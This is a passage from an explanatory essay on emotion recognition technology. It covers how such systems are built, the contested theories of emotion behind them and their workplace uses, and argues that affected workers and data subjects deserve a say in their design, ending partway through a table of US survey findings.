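# How people affected by emotion recognition can take part in its design and challenge its assumptions

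## What emotion recognition does and whom it affects

Emotion recognition is the automatic inference of emotional states from signals such as the face, voice, written text, gait, heart rate or skin conductance. Vendors and journalists usually call it "emotion AI". The research field behind it is affective computing, which takes its name from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. For *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, a 2020 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Greene drew on conversations with more than 200 people in industry, government, universities and the press. Greene found that the meanings of these terms varied between speakers and sometimes within a single document. This makes it harder for people to object to a system, because "it reads emotions" can mean several different things.

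An emotion recognition system may be meant to identify what a person feels, what the person expresses, or what somebody else perceives. Take an employee who writes to her manager, "Happy to redo the slides tonight!" She may feel resentment, express cheerfulness, and give the manager the impression that she is nervous. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) treats these as separate tasks, along with others such as inferring what a text makes its reader feel, or simply whether its words are emotional, regardless of whose emotions they are. Mohammad notes that many systems do only the last of these, even when their stated goal is one of the others. Such a system would probably label the employee's message as joy. He argues that no machine can infer a person's true emotional state. At best, it captures what someone is trying to convey or what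 an observer perceives, and it often gets that wrong too.

### How developers build a system

Most projects choose a task, collect data, label them, train a model, evaluate it and deploy it. Each step contains a decision that is hard to see in the finished product. One example of such a product is software meant to flag unhappy callers at a call centre.

The developer first defines the task by deciding what "unhappy" will mean. The system can aim to detect what the caller feels, what the caller lets show, or what a listener would think the caller feels. The developer also chooses between judging individual callers and tracking a trend over thousands of calls. Tracking trends is safer because a system usually has little information about any one person and relies on patterns from other people. Mohammad warns that this attributes the majority's habits to individuals who don't share them. At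 this step, he also asks why the task should be automated at all and who gains power if it works.

Then somebody has to find recordings to train the model. Old calls from the same centre, actors reading lines and clips from the internet all contain different voices, so the choice of recordings determines whose way of sounding unhappy counts as an example. Material from the internet over-represents people who are Western, English-speaking and well off.

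The model learns from recordings that people have labelled with emotions. Listeners, often crowd workers who have never met the speaker, hear each clip and pick an emotion from a list. Their labels record the emotion they perceive, which may differ from what the speaker felt. The developer decides which emotions are on the list, who listens, and how to resolve disagreements, usually by majority vote. The developer then treats the labels as "ground truth", meaning the correct answers for training and scoring the model.

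The model can be as simple as a list of words labelled with emotions, or it can be a large pre-trained model that the developer adjusts with a small set of labelled examples. Accuracy gets most of the attention, but Mohammad lists other things that developers trade against it: energy use, how much personal data the method needs, and whether anyone can work out why it produced a given result. Being able to explain a result matters a good deal to a caller or an agent who wants to dispute a score.

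To evaluate the model, the developer holds back some labelled clips and counts how often the model's output matches the labels. The developer also decides what score is good enough, and whether to publish one overall figure or separate figures for different groups of people. The test only measures agreement with the labels, so if the listeners mistook a flat voice for coldness, a model that repeats their mistake will score well.

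Once the system is deployed, the call centre, rather than the developer, decides whose calls to analyse, who sees the results and what happens to an agent whose callers keep sounding angry. The purposes for which the data are used can also change over time. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a bank that starts collecting emotional data "to better understand our customers", uses them to improve service, and later tries to predict creditworthiness from them. The customers never agreed to this last use, and the data may not be valid for it.

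### Theories of emotion behind the labels

Any set of emotion labels rests on some theory of what an emotion is, even if nobody on the project deliberately chose one. The best known is basic emotion theory, which goes back to work by the psychologist Paul Ekman in the 1960s. It holds that a few emotions, such as joy, sadness and fear, are more fundamental than the rest, and that people everywhere show them through similar facial expressions. Psychologists have since discredited or cast doubt on much of it, including the idea of a fixed link between expression and emotion.

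Dimensional theory describes an emotional state using scales instead of categories, usually valence (pleasant to unpleasant), arousal (sluggish to active) and dominance (in control or not). A system based on this theory might report "unpleasant, highly aroused" without specifying whether the person is angry or afraid.

In appraisal theory, an emotion arises from a person's own evaluation of an event. This easily explains why reactions vary. For example, two people who lose their jobs may feel different emotions if one sees a disaster and the other a way out. Critics ask whether emotions can also arise without appraisal, and whether emotions shape the evaluations that are supposed to produce them.

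The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion goes further. It holds that the brain builds each emotion from past experience, the situation and signals from the body, and that the mapping from signals to emotions differs from person to person. Movements and tones of voice "don't have inherent emotional meaning", Barrett told The Atlantic. According to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, she says Americans scowl only about 35 percent of the time when they are angry. A detector that relied on scowls would miss most of their anger.

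Developers have nonetheless relied heavily on the weakest theory, that of basic emotions. Ong wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of systems implicitly assume it, and The Atlantic found in 2026 that many workplace products still do. This seems to be more because of cost than because developers believe the theory. Human labels are expensive, and a theory with about six emotions needs fewer of them than one in which everything depends on context. Mohammad rightly notes that a system can use words like "joy" and "guilt" without endorsing Ekman's theory, since people do talk about their feelings that way.

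Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn about emotions from general text. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tests whether these models can reason as appraisal theory suggests, by considering how a situation fits a person's goals, or merely react to emotional words. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models of different sizes and reports that the larger ones arrange emotions into a hierarchy of broader and narrower states. The models' errors in recognising emotions also mirrored human biases, so a developer who skips the labelling step can still end up with the prejudices of observers.

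### Where people meet these systems

Emotion recognition is most visible at work. HRD's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?* reports that the technology is used mainly in call centres, trucking and fast food, and is now spreading to offices. According to Tech Brew, the insurer MetLife has for years used software that tracks the energy, pace and tone of its call-centre agents' voices and shows a coffee cup on the screen when an agent sounds tired. In 2026, Burger King began testing a headset chatbot that rates how friendly its workers sound. The Decoder also lists office chairs with biosensors tested by the furniture maker Framery, add-ons that score the mood of messages in the chat program Slack, and tools that analyse job applicants' faces and voices.

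Nobody seems to know how large the emotion recognition industry is. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan, in Interactions' *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), cites an analysis of 229 vendors that sell emotion recognition for hiring and employment, and a forecast that the market for affective computing will reach $446.6 billion by 2032. The Atlantic's figure for emotion AI was $9 billion by 2030. The first forecast is about fifty times the second, which suggests that the forecasters are counting different things, and neither number deserves much weight. Patent filings do suggest continued interest. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions filings by Microsoft on expressions and body language in meetings and by Amazon and Nvidia on emotion in audio, but notes that companies never commercialise most of what they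 patent. Some governments have started to restrict the technology. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the governor signed a ban on predicting workers' emotional states from biometric data.

Outside the workplace, the uses are more mixed, and some are plainly helpful. People are bad at remembering how they felt last week, so software that helps a patient keep track can give a clinician a fuller history. Researchers study loneliness or stress across a population by analysing the emotional language in large collections of posts. Consumer products are multiplying. At the World AI Conference in China in July 2026, exhibitors showed an AI tutor that adjusts its wording and pace to a pupil's changing mood and a ring that monitors the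 wearer's emotional health, according to *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The outlet's reporter also found that noise in the hall made the results less stable.

All of these products were built specifically to read emotions, but general chatbots and voice assistants can also include this as a feature. In May 2025 Google announced an early feature for its Gemini models in which the model "detects emotion in the user's voice and responds appropriately" (reproduced in AI Singapore's *Updates to Gemini 2.5 from Google DeepMind*, 2025). Google's *Live API capabilities guide* presents this "affective dialog" as one of many options that programmers building voice applications can switch on with a short setting. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, only the older 2.5 model requires that setting, and the instructions don't apply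 to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. The page doesn't specify whether the newer model responds to emotion by default. Phone users received an updated Gemini Live in November 2025, which probably runs on the 2.5 voice model, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025).

Text chatbots need no separate emotion recognition feature, since some ability to recognise users' emotions comes with the general ability to handle language. This creates a problem for consultation that does not arise in the call centre. When someone tells an assistant about a terrible day, it infers their emotions, much as a call-centre system infers an agent's, but there may be no emotion project whose plans that person could have seen and no separate launch they could have contested.

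### Who is involved

Ong sorts the parties by what they do. The Developer designs, trains and maintains the system. The Operator deploys it and acts on its output. The Emoter, more commonly called the data subject, is the person whose emotions the system analyses. Regulators make the rules from outside the interaction. Ong separated Developers from Operators because each could otherwise blame the other when something goes wrong. The Developer has to show that the system is valid and benefits the Emoter, a duty Ong calls Provable Beneficence. The Operator's duty, Responsible Stewardship, is to keep to a stated purpose, check what the system does in practice, and handle consent and data with care.

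Responsibility is harder to divide when an Operator uses a system on people unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a Developer trained a system on white faces in Europe and the United States, and an Operator wants to use it in Asia. The Operator can't look inside the system, and the Developer has no incentive to pay for new tests. Ong argues that the Operator remains responsible and must demand proof of validity as part of the contract, supplying data if necessary. Sometimes one party has two roles. A company that builds its own tool is both Developer and Operator. A government that watches public spaces for safety is both Operator and Regulator, so it wants more data while also being responsible for weighing people's privacy.

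Labellers have no role of their own in the framework. Ong discusses them as a source of bias, because untrained crowd workers may misunderstand the instructions or bring cultural prejudice to the faces they judge. Mohammad also notes that reading suicidal or abusive posts all day can harm labellers. The framework also leaves out third parties, the people whom nobody set out to measure but whom the system picks up or affects anyway. According to The Irish Times, Meta has patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions from voice and surroundings. Such a device could easily record a friend at the same table. A text system can likewise infer the emotional state of someone whom a post only mentions.

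Even among the main parties, the word "user" can mislead. CallFinder, a product that Interactions describes, analyses the emotions of both customers and agents during calls. The company that runs the call centre buys it, and supervisors probably use the scores. The agents and customers it measures probably had no part in the purchase, and the customers may not know that the product exists. A developer could do months of "user research" with supervisors and satisfy them all without ever speaking to an agent.

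Buyers and users can also have different aims. Ong imagines a school that buys "engagement detection" to improve its teaching, but individual teachers use it to mark down pupils who seem inattentive, some of whom have attention deficits or trouble at home. He recommends that Operators monitor how the system is used in practice and appoint an internal "consumer advocate" to argue from the Emoter's point of view. Emoters get the right to consent, to opt out and to have their data destroyed, though Ong concedes that job applicants, employees and students often can't opt out. His recommendations give Emoters no part in the talks between Developer and Operator, and the advocate who represents them works for the Operator.

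### Mohammad's ethics sheet

Saif Mohammad, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada who studies how people express emotions in language, examined the assumptions behind emotion recognition in an ethics sheet that he finished in 2021 and that appeared in print in 2022. An ethics sheet, a format he had proposed earlier in 2021, collects the ethical considerations for a whole task instead of for one dataset or product. This one contains fifty considerations in five groups: task design; data; method; impact and evaluation; and the implications for privacy and social groups. It focuses on text, but many of its points also apply to faces and voices.

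Mohammad wants people to think about why to automate, how, and what would count as success well before they start building these systems, but he takes no position on whether anyone should build them. He says the sheet should, among other benefits, bring stakeholders into contact with each other, help them "challenge assumptions made by researchers and developers", and help in developing strategies against harm. One of its fifty considerations is participatory design, under the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us".

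Mohammad wrote the sheet mainly for researchers, engineers, developers and educators who build, use or teach the technology. He thought much of the text should also be accessible to policymakers and to people whom the technology affects, and he hoped it would lead to another sheet written mainly for non-technical readers. He discussed drafts with scholars in computer science, psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and the social sciences, then published a version as a blog post and invited comments. He did not claim to speak for the field, and he asked for dissent and for rival sheets from other groups because he was wary of a single authoritative list.

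## Which assumptions can be challenged, and why affected people are entitled to challenge them

An assumption is a claim that a design depends on but its developers don't test. Developers of call-centre software, for instance, usually don't test whether the callers listeners labelled "unhappy" were unhappy, although the product depends on those labels being right. Better engineering won't fix this, because a model's agreement with the labels can rise from 80 to 95 percent without anyone learning more about the callers.

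Much of emotion recognition relies on six such assumptions. Evidence could count against each of them, and data subjects often have evidence that developers lack.

### Outward signs reveal inner states

Psychologists have tested this assumption most thoroughly for faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the "common view" that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness, and have similarly characteristic expressions for disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, so an onlooker can infer the feeling from the face. This inference works only if, across situations and cultures, people usually make the face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity).

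Reliability was weak. Barrett has a stake in this dispute because she developed the theory of constructed emotion, but the main figures come from other researchers, who pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19 percent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the face and a measure of the emotion was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but still in a minority of episodes.

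Less is known about specificity, because most studies never report how often people make the face without the emotion. Even a low rate can make the face a poor guide to the emotion. Suppose a camera records an agent at 1,000 moments. She is angry in 100 of them and scowls in 20 of those. She also scowls in 5 percent of the other 900, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. That adds 45 scowls, so software that detected every scowl and labeled it anger would mislabel 45 of her 65 scowls, or more than two-thirds.

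For example, many psychologists took the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, for a sign of authentic happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

When researchers ask people to pose the faces they believe they make, the results fit the common view much better than spontaneous faces do. But in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers coded photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios, and found moderately reliable and specific faces for only three of 13 emotion categories: fear, happiness and surprise. Barrett and colleagues argue that a scowl can be one expression of anger rather than the only one, and that products sold as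 emotion detectors actually detect facial movements.

Defenders of the link between emotions and facial expressions have replied, and much of the argument is now about what counts as a strong effect. The meta-analysis *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reported an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions, 0.23 when partial ones were also counted, and a correlation of 0.30. It concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), treated the same figures as robust evidence for the opposite. It pointed out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had included more of the relevant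 studies.

Both sides can be right about the correlation of 0.30. It is respectable evidence for a theory of emotion that faces and feelings are connected, but it is close to useless to a supervisor who wants to know how one agent feels, because the intensity of the face accounts for about 9 percent (0.30 squared) of the variation in the intensity of the reported emotion.

The defenders' largest study also gives very little support to scoring an employee, though it does support measuring how an audience responds to a film. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers what they felt. Facial expressions averaged across many viewers predicted the average feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the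 United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Even those low figures measure how well one viewer's face predicts what viewers in general felt, which may not be what that viewer felt. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, which probably made the task easier than it would be in an office. The lead author works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion AI, so hostility towards the technology doesn't explain the modest results for individuals.

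Newer work still links expressions to emotions, but less tightly. In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) introduce a journal issue on how people and animals produce expressions. They regard expressions as evolved and informative, but write that people also regulate them, so an expression is not "a direct readout of an internal state". In the same issue, Keltner and Monroy (2026) still defend a basic emotion approach in *The expression of awe*. Their evidence for awe is a coordinated pattern of mouth, gaze, voice and head movements that has "some degree of universality". A still image of a face captures only part of that pattern.

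Adding other signals doesn't clearly make the assumption valid. Barrett and colleagues report similar variability in heart rate and skin conductance. Mohammad thinks language reveals more about the mind than the face does, but he sees no evidence that words reveal a substantial part of what someone feels.

For any particular product, the useful evidence would be a count of how often the sign it detects did not match what the person felt. A call centre cannot get that count from its recordings alone, because only the agent knows that she was smiling through a migraine.

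### A fixed list of emotions fits everyone

The US National Science Foundation's online record of *What should we do with Emotion AI?*, a 2024 conference panel, lists a survey of 204 affective computing papers. Of these, 151 applied basic emotion theory, which starts from a short list of emotions. Another 48 applied dimensional theory, and only 5 applied the theory of constructed emotion.

The assumption fails if some people's feelings fall outside the list, or if some groups divide up emotions differently. There is evidence for both. In the common view, a wide-eyed, gasping face expresses fear, but according to Barrett and colleagues, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpret it as threat or anger. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania.

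Researchers who believe that emotions have distinct expressions have also abandoned the short list of six classic emotions. Cowen and colleagues found that English-speaking and Japanese viewers shared at least 21 kinds of emotional experience, and they say that those six capture less than a third of the variation in people's responses. In a debate published in *Emotion Researcher*, Keltner and Cordaro, who both defend basic emotions, accepted that some emotions have no distinct facial expression.

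In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to tell stories from their own lives about 22 positive emotions, and then to pick the few seconds of video in which they thought they had expressed each one most intensely. Nine emotions had their own facial pattern. Eight shared a pattern with one other emotion, as hope and inspiration did with raised eyebrows. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial actions. A longer list of emotions therefore improves the vocabulary, but some of the emotions on it have no specific facial actions for a camera to detect.

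Scales for pleasantness and arousal may be less consistent across cultures than the list of emotions they would replace. In the study by Cowen and colleagues, English-speaking and Japanese viewers agreed closely on many specific emotions, such as amusement and sadness, with correlations above 0.9. The correlation was 0.74 for pleasantness and about zero for arousal. The Japanese group had only 61 people, far fewer than the English-speaking group, so the result needs to be replicated, but it should worry developers who regard the scales as culturally neutral.

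The people an emotion recognition system would classify are well placed to notice which emotions its list leaves out. A call-centre agent might explain that she spends most of her day politely impatient, which is neither angry nor calm. Testing won't reveal the gap, because the people who labelled the test data chose from the same list.

### The detected emotion is about the present situation

Software that flags anger in a caller's voice doesn't identify what she is angry about. The operator supplies the cause, usually by assuming that she is angry with the company or the agent, but she may have just had a row with her landlord. Mohammad treats working out who or what evoked an emotion as a separate task from recognising the emotion, and many products only recognise the emotion.

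Manokara and colleagues demonstrated this problem while studying something else. Their participants sat alone in a laboratory room and talked to a camera about the past. For 19 of the 22 emotions, people reported feeling the emotion fairly intensely as they told the story. An emotion detector might have picked up elation or triumph, even though nothing in the room had caused it. People also feel emotions about past events at work, such as when they remember a funeral during a meeting.

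Basic emotion theory and the theory of constructed emotion now both accept that context affects how people perceive emotion in faces. According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, traditional basic emotion theory held that an observer could read a face regardless of context. Newer versions accept that context changes what observers perceive, but still treat certain facial expressions as signals of certain emotions. In the theory of constructed emotion, an observer makes a best guess from all the information available.

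A developer could respond by giving the software more context, such as the transcript, the caller's earlier complaints or the agent's shift pattern. This would help with causes that the company can record, but not with the landlord or the illnesses that Mohammad lists as affecting people's emotional lives, such as Parkinson's disease, depression and heart disease. The data subject knows about these and may have good reasons not to tell her employer. If the system can only be right when she explains herself, the developer should ask her before building it whether she would be willing to.

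### Neurotypical expression is the norm

"Neurodiversity" is the usual term for variation in how people's brains work, including autism, and "neurotypical" describes the majority. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is much more common among autistic people than in the general population, but plenty of people have one without the other.

Mohammad writes that most machine-learning work on emotion has ignored all of this and implicitly catered to neurotypical people. Besides producing wrong scores, a system that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion leads its users to see those ways as normal. If the software labels an autistic agent's even tone as cold, her supervisor may start to hear it as cold too.

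Much of the underlying research has the same gap. The sections on adults in the review by Barrett and colleagues cover healthy adults. Manokara and colleagues recruited only people who reported no mental health conditions and no history of voice, speech or language disorders. These restrictions are sensible for a laboratory study, but they mean a developer can't use such findings to vouch for a system that will score every job applicant. Barrett and colleagues also mention that treatment programmes often teach autistic people to recognise the standard faces, and that this training carries over poorly to everyday life, which would make sense if everyday faces seldom look like the standard ones.

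Mohammad recommends publishing separate error rates for neurodivergent and neurotypical people, which would test the assumption directly. He also suggests asking labellers whether they are neurodivergent, if they are comfortable saying so, and reporting the answers only for the group as a whole. But these figures depend on people disclosing a diagnosis, and a job applicant has good reason to keep one private. Autistic people's organisations can describe common misreadings without identifying individual applicants, so they are a better starting point than the operator's records.

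### Greater accuracy means less harm

Barrett and colleagues object to calling agreement with human labels "accuracy", because every measure of emotion that scientists compare faces with depends on somebody's judgement. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, software typically classifies 50 to 70 percent of spontaneous expressions correctly, and human observers 15 to 65 percent. Software that made fewer mistakes would do less harm, for example by wrongly marking fewer agents as hostile.

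Other harms get worse as the system becomes more accurate. Mohammad's examples include governments that look for dissidents by detecting people's attitudes to the authorities, and advertisers who target people when they are emotionally vulnerable. An insurer might infer a mental health condition from someone's posts and raise the premium, which Mohammad considers inappropriate whether or not the inference is correct. In hiring, he notes that there is little or no evidence that even accurate personality tests are useful for choosing staff, so a perfectly accurate system could still reject applicants for no good reason.

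*What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024) quotes an interview in which Rosalind Picard, who founded affective computing, said that some current use of the technology "worries me so deeply" that she was holding back from a lot of possible work. Her concern was about what people do with the technology, which accuracy scores don't measure.

Testing this assumption requires finding out what happens after a *correct* result. Agents know whether a "tired" score leads to a break or a warning, usually before the developer does.

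### The data subject benefits

Developers often present emotion recognition as a service to the people whose emotions it analyses. This may well be true for a patient who uses software to keep a mood diary, and she can judge for herself because she sees the results. The claim is much less obviously true when somebody else buys the system.

The record of *What should we do with Emotion AI?* also lists a study of 58 US patent applications for monitoring emotions or mental health. The inventors promised better care and better communication between patients and clinicians, but the researchers found that the applications portrayed people with mental health conditions as unpredictable and incapable of exercising agency. An inventor who sees patients that way has little reason to ask them whether they want the product. Another study in the list covers the websites of the 229 hiring vendors. The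 vendors marketed their products to employers as a solution to inaccurate hiring, candidates who don't fit, and candidates who aren't authentic. Applicants benefit only if what the employer wants also suits them.

The operator holds some of the evidence about who gains, such as records of sick leave, discipline and resignations. Data subjects can say whether they would rather have had the money spent on something else, which those records don't show. A call-centre operator could find out in an afternoon whether its agents would prefer the software or ten more minutes between difficult calls.

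### Emotion as information or as interaction

Several of these assumptions depend on the idea that an emotion is a fact inside a person, which a machine can extract and pass on. Researchers in human-computer interaction have disputed this for more than twenty years. Boehner, de Paula and colleagues (2005) proposed a different model, in which people construct and experience emotion socially and culture shapes it as it unfolds. In a follow-up, *How emotion is made and measured* (2007), Boehner, DePaula and colleagues argued that computer scientists had added emotion to their existing model of the mind without changing the model, and so treated emotion as one more internal, individual and clearly bounded thing to process.

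On the informational view, an agent whose voice tightens during a call is either irritated or not, and the software is either right or wrong. On the interactional view, the tightening has no settled meaning yet. Its meaning depends on how the caller responds, how the agent later interprets it and what that workplace regards as rude. A dashboard that displays "irritated" becomes part of the exchange and may well cause irritation.

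Boehner and colleagues wanted designers to help people understand and interpret emotion instead of trying to sense and transmit it. *Mirror Ritual* (Rajcic and McCormack, 2020) describes a mirror that does roughly this. A hidden camera films the person's face, and a model sorts it into one of seven categories, such as sadness, fear or neutral. The program turns the result into a word, for example "glad" for a weak reading of happiness and "ecstatic" for a strong one. A language model then writes a poem from that word, and the poem appears on the glass. The person decides whether the poem has anything to do with how they feel.

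The mirror uses an ordinary emotion classifier, trained on pictures that other people had labelled, but Rajcic and McCormack give authority over the result to the person in front of it. They argue that only that person can determine whether the system has understood them, and that a machine has no more right than another person to tell someone what they feel.

This approach suits mirrors better than it suits public health. A researcher who wants to know whether loneliness rose during a pandemic needs a measurement, and Cowen and colleagues' averages suggest that there is something to measure. The stakes are also lower with mirrors, since nobody loses a job because of a bad poem. Still, whether emotion is information or interaction changes what participation is for. If emotion is information, affected people can help correct a measurement that would exist without them. But if it is interaction,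 the result isn't finished until they have taken part, and a developer who leaves them out has built the wrong thing. Two other arguments entitle affected people to a hearing on either view.

### The argument from knowledge

This argument starts from what developers need to find out:

1. Whether an emotion recognition system works, and whom it harms, depends on facts about what people feel, how they show it and what happens to them where the system operates.
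2. Affected people know some of these facts, and developers don't.
3. Developers can't reliably get these facts without affected people's help.
4. Anyone who makes a decision with serious consequences for others should obtain the relevant facts that they can reasonably get.

Developers should therefore find out what affected people know, early enough to act on it. In pilot versions of the study by Cowen and colleagues, for example, some participants told the researchers that they had been suppressing their reactions, so the researchers changed the instructions. The recordings alone might not have shown the suppression, since a suppressed reaction can look like no reaction.

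The obvious weak point is the claim that people know what they feel. Mohammad accepts that nobody can fully determine their own emotional state. People also often don't know how they look. Barrett and colleagues note that people's beliefs about their own behaviour often reflect stereotypes, which may partly explain why posed faces differ so much from spontaneous ones. Memory for past moods is poor too, and asking people what they feel may change the answer. Rajcic and McCormack cite preliminary evidence that prompting people with an emotion concept can lead them to experience the emotion.

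Most of the evidence against the six assumptions doesn't depend on people identifying their own feelings correctly. An agent may be unsure whether she felt anger or exhaustion at 3:15, but she is unlikely to be wrong that her father is in hospital, that she frowns at small print, or that her supervisor reads the scores aloud on Fridays. Where her feelings are in question, the alternative to her account is the judgement of a stranger who heard a ten-second clip. No existing instrument can settle the question independently of human judgements, because researchers have to validate any such instrument against them.

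A more awkward objection comes from neuroscience. Nikolic and colleagues report that Ralph Adolphs, one of Barrett's co-authors in 2019, has since proposed that expressions are largely independent of conscious emotional experience. On that view, an emotional state could exist without the person feeling it, and a vendor could claim to detect the state even when the person sincerely denies it. This position is coherent, but the vendor would have to stop telling customers that the product shows how people *feel*, and would need some other way to establish that the state was there, because a person's unawareness of a state is not evidence that she is in it.

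Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing emotions, poses a harder problem because people who have it may be unable to say what they felt. Some estimates suggest that it affects around half of autistic people, so a consultation that only asks "how did that make you feel?" would fail many of the people whom the system is most likely to misread. They can still know how a score affected their working week and object to being scored. Psychologists also have questionnaires that measure the difficulty, such as the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, so organisers can plan for it and ask about events and bodily sensations instead. Alexithymia therefore limits one method of consultation, but it also gives developers another reason to consult this group, since neurotypical colleagues are unlikely to guess what the difficulty is like.

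Another objection is that affected people hold mistaken beliefs about the technology. Barrett and colleagues found the common view in emojis, preschool posters, television dramas and training for airport security staff, so data subjects have absorbed it too. Some will welcome a system because they think that faces don't lie, and others will fear that it reads their minds. Many developers build on basic emotion theory themselves, so they are in a poor position to complain. Still, the objection is partly right, because finding out whether scowls generally indicate anger takes experiments, not agents' opinions. But agents can help establish whether they themselves scowl when they concentrate. Organisers can also explain what the system does before asking for opinions about it. Even false beliefs are worth knowing about, because an agent who thinks the software rewards smiling will smile more,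 which will change the data.

The argument gives affected people no power. Under it, developers have a reason to listen only until they have the facts. A company could interview twenty agents, learn exactly how the system would hurt them, go ahead anyway, and still satisfy all four premises.

### The argument from fairness

The argument from fairness does not depend on anyone's expertise:

1. People who must live with the significant consequences of a decision have a claim to a say in it, whatever they know.
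2. Decisions to build an emotion recognition system, and to use it on particular people, can have significant consequences for them.
3. Many of those people can't avoid the consequences by going elsewhere or opting out.

People affected by emotion recognition have a claim to a say in decisions about its design. Similarly, a patient who knows nothing about surgery may refuse an operation because it is her body. The surgeon knows far more about the risks but still has to ask her.

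The strength of employees' claim to a say in a decision depends on what is at stake. An employer could point out that managers often make decisions that affect staff, and that nobody expects a vote on a new telephone system. But a telephone system doesn't produce a daily judgement about an agent's inner life that could affect her pay. Mohammad thinks that emotions define who people are in a way that few other attributes do, which would make this sort of judgement unusually intrusive even when it is correct. The argument also covers other intrusive monitoring at work, which seems an acceptable consequence.

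Affected people can elect the lawmakers who regulate employers, but this gives them little say in how a particular operator uses emotion recognition. Some places have no rules on it, and where rules exist, they only set the limits within which an operator chooses. A legislature that allows the software for safety purposes hasn't decided whether one haulage firm should point a camera at its drivers, or who should see the footage.

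The most serious difficulty is with the opening premise, that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Almost any decision affects many people. A call centre's purchase of emotion recognition affects its agents and callers, but also the agents' families, the shareholders and the rival vendor that lost the contract. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that the principle, taken seriously, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's well-known counterexample, four men want to marry the same woman, and her choice affects all of them deeply, but none is entitled to a vote on it.

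The best reply is to narrow the principle and to scale it to what people have at stake. Nozick's suitors have no say because the woman is deciding about her own life and they remain free to run theirs, whereas an operator who installs emotion recognition is deciding what to do to other people. Some theorists therefore restrict the claim to people whom a decision puts under somebody's authority. Agents who must work under the software clearly qualify, but the rival vendor, who only loses some business, does not. People should also have more say when they have more at stake. Agents whom the system scores on every shift would have a strong claim, and callers whom it analyses once a year would have a weaker one, which a clear notice and an easy way to decline might satisfy. Shareholders would get no say beyond the votes they already have.

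Some cases remain hard to place. When someone's wearable device picks up the voice of a friend at the table, the friend is under nobody's authority and may never find out that it happened. Such borderline cases don't weaken the agents' claim, and neither does a lack of self-knowledge. An agent with alexithymia may be able to tell a developer less about her feelings than her colleagues can about theirs, but she has just as strong a claim to a say in whether the software scores her feelings.

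## What data subjects say in surveys and interviews

Researchers usually study attitudes to emotion recognition by describing a system to people and asking how they would feel about being subject to it. Much of the US work comes from Nazanin Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan. Three of the group's papers draw on the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate surveys would be.

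### A survey of American workers and patients

The survey used vignettes, short invented scenarios that differ in a few controlled details. In one, an employer's software infers employees' emotional states from what they say and how they say it, to diagnose mental illness earlier. The researchers paired each of 14 purposes with each of two inputs, either images and video or speech and text, to make 28 workplace scenarios, and wrote another 28 for health care. After rating the scenarios, respondents described in their own words any personal benefits and concerns they saw.

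Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed 395 written answers about work from US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the answers, 289 came from a sample matched to the US population by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from an extra sample of people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one, and a person could raise several.

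| Theme in the answers about work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong results that employers would believe | 36% |
| Unfair decisions about firing, promotion or benefits | 33.4% |
| No benefit to the respondent at all | 32% |
| More support for, and awareness of, health conditions | 30.6% |
| Emotions are irrelevant to the employer | 20% |
| More power for employers over employees | 19.7% |
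| Early detection of health conditions | 15.9% |
| Discrimination against marginalised groups | 15.9% |
| Better management of performance and workload | 15.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% |
| Worse performance at work | 8.1% |
| Changing one's behaviour to suit the software | 7.6% |
| Quitting, declining a job or withholding consent | 3.5% |

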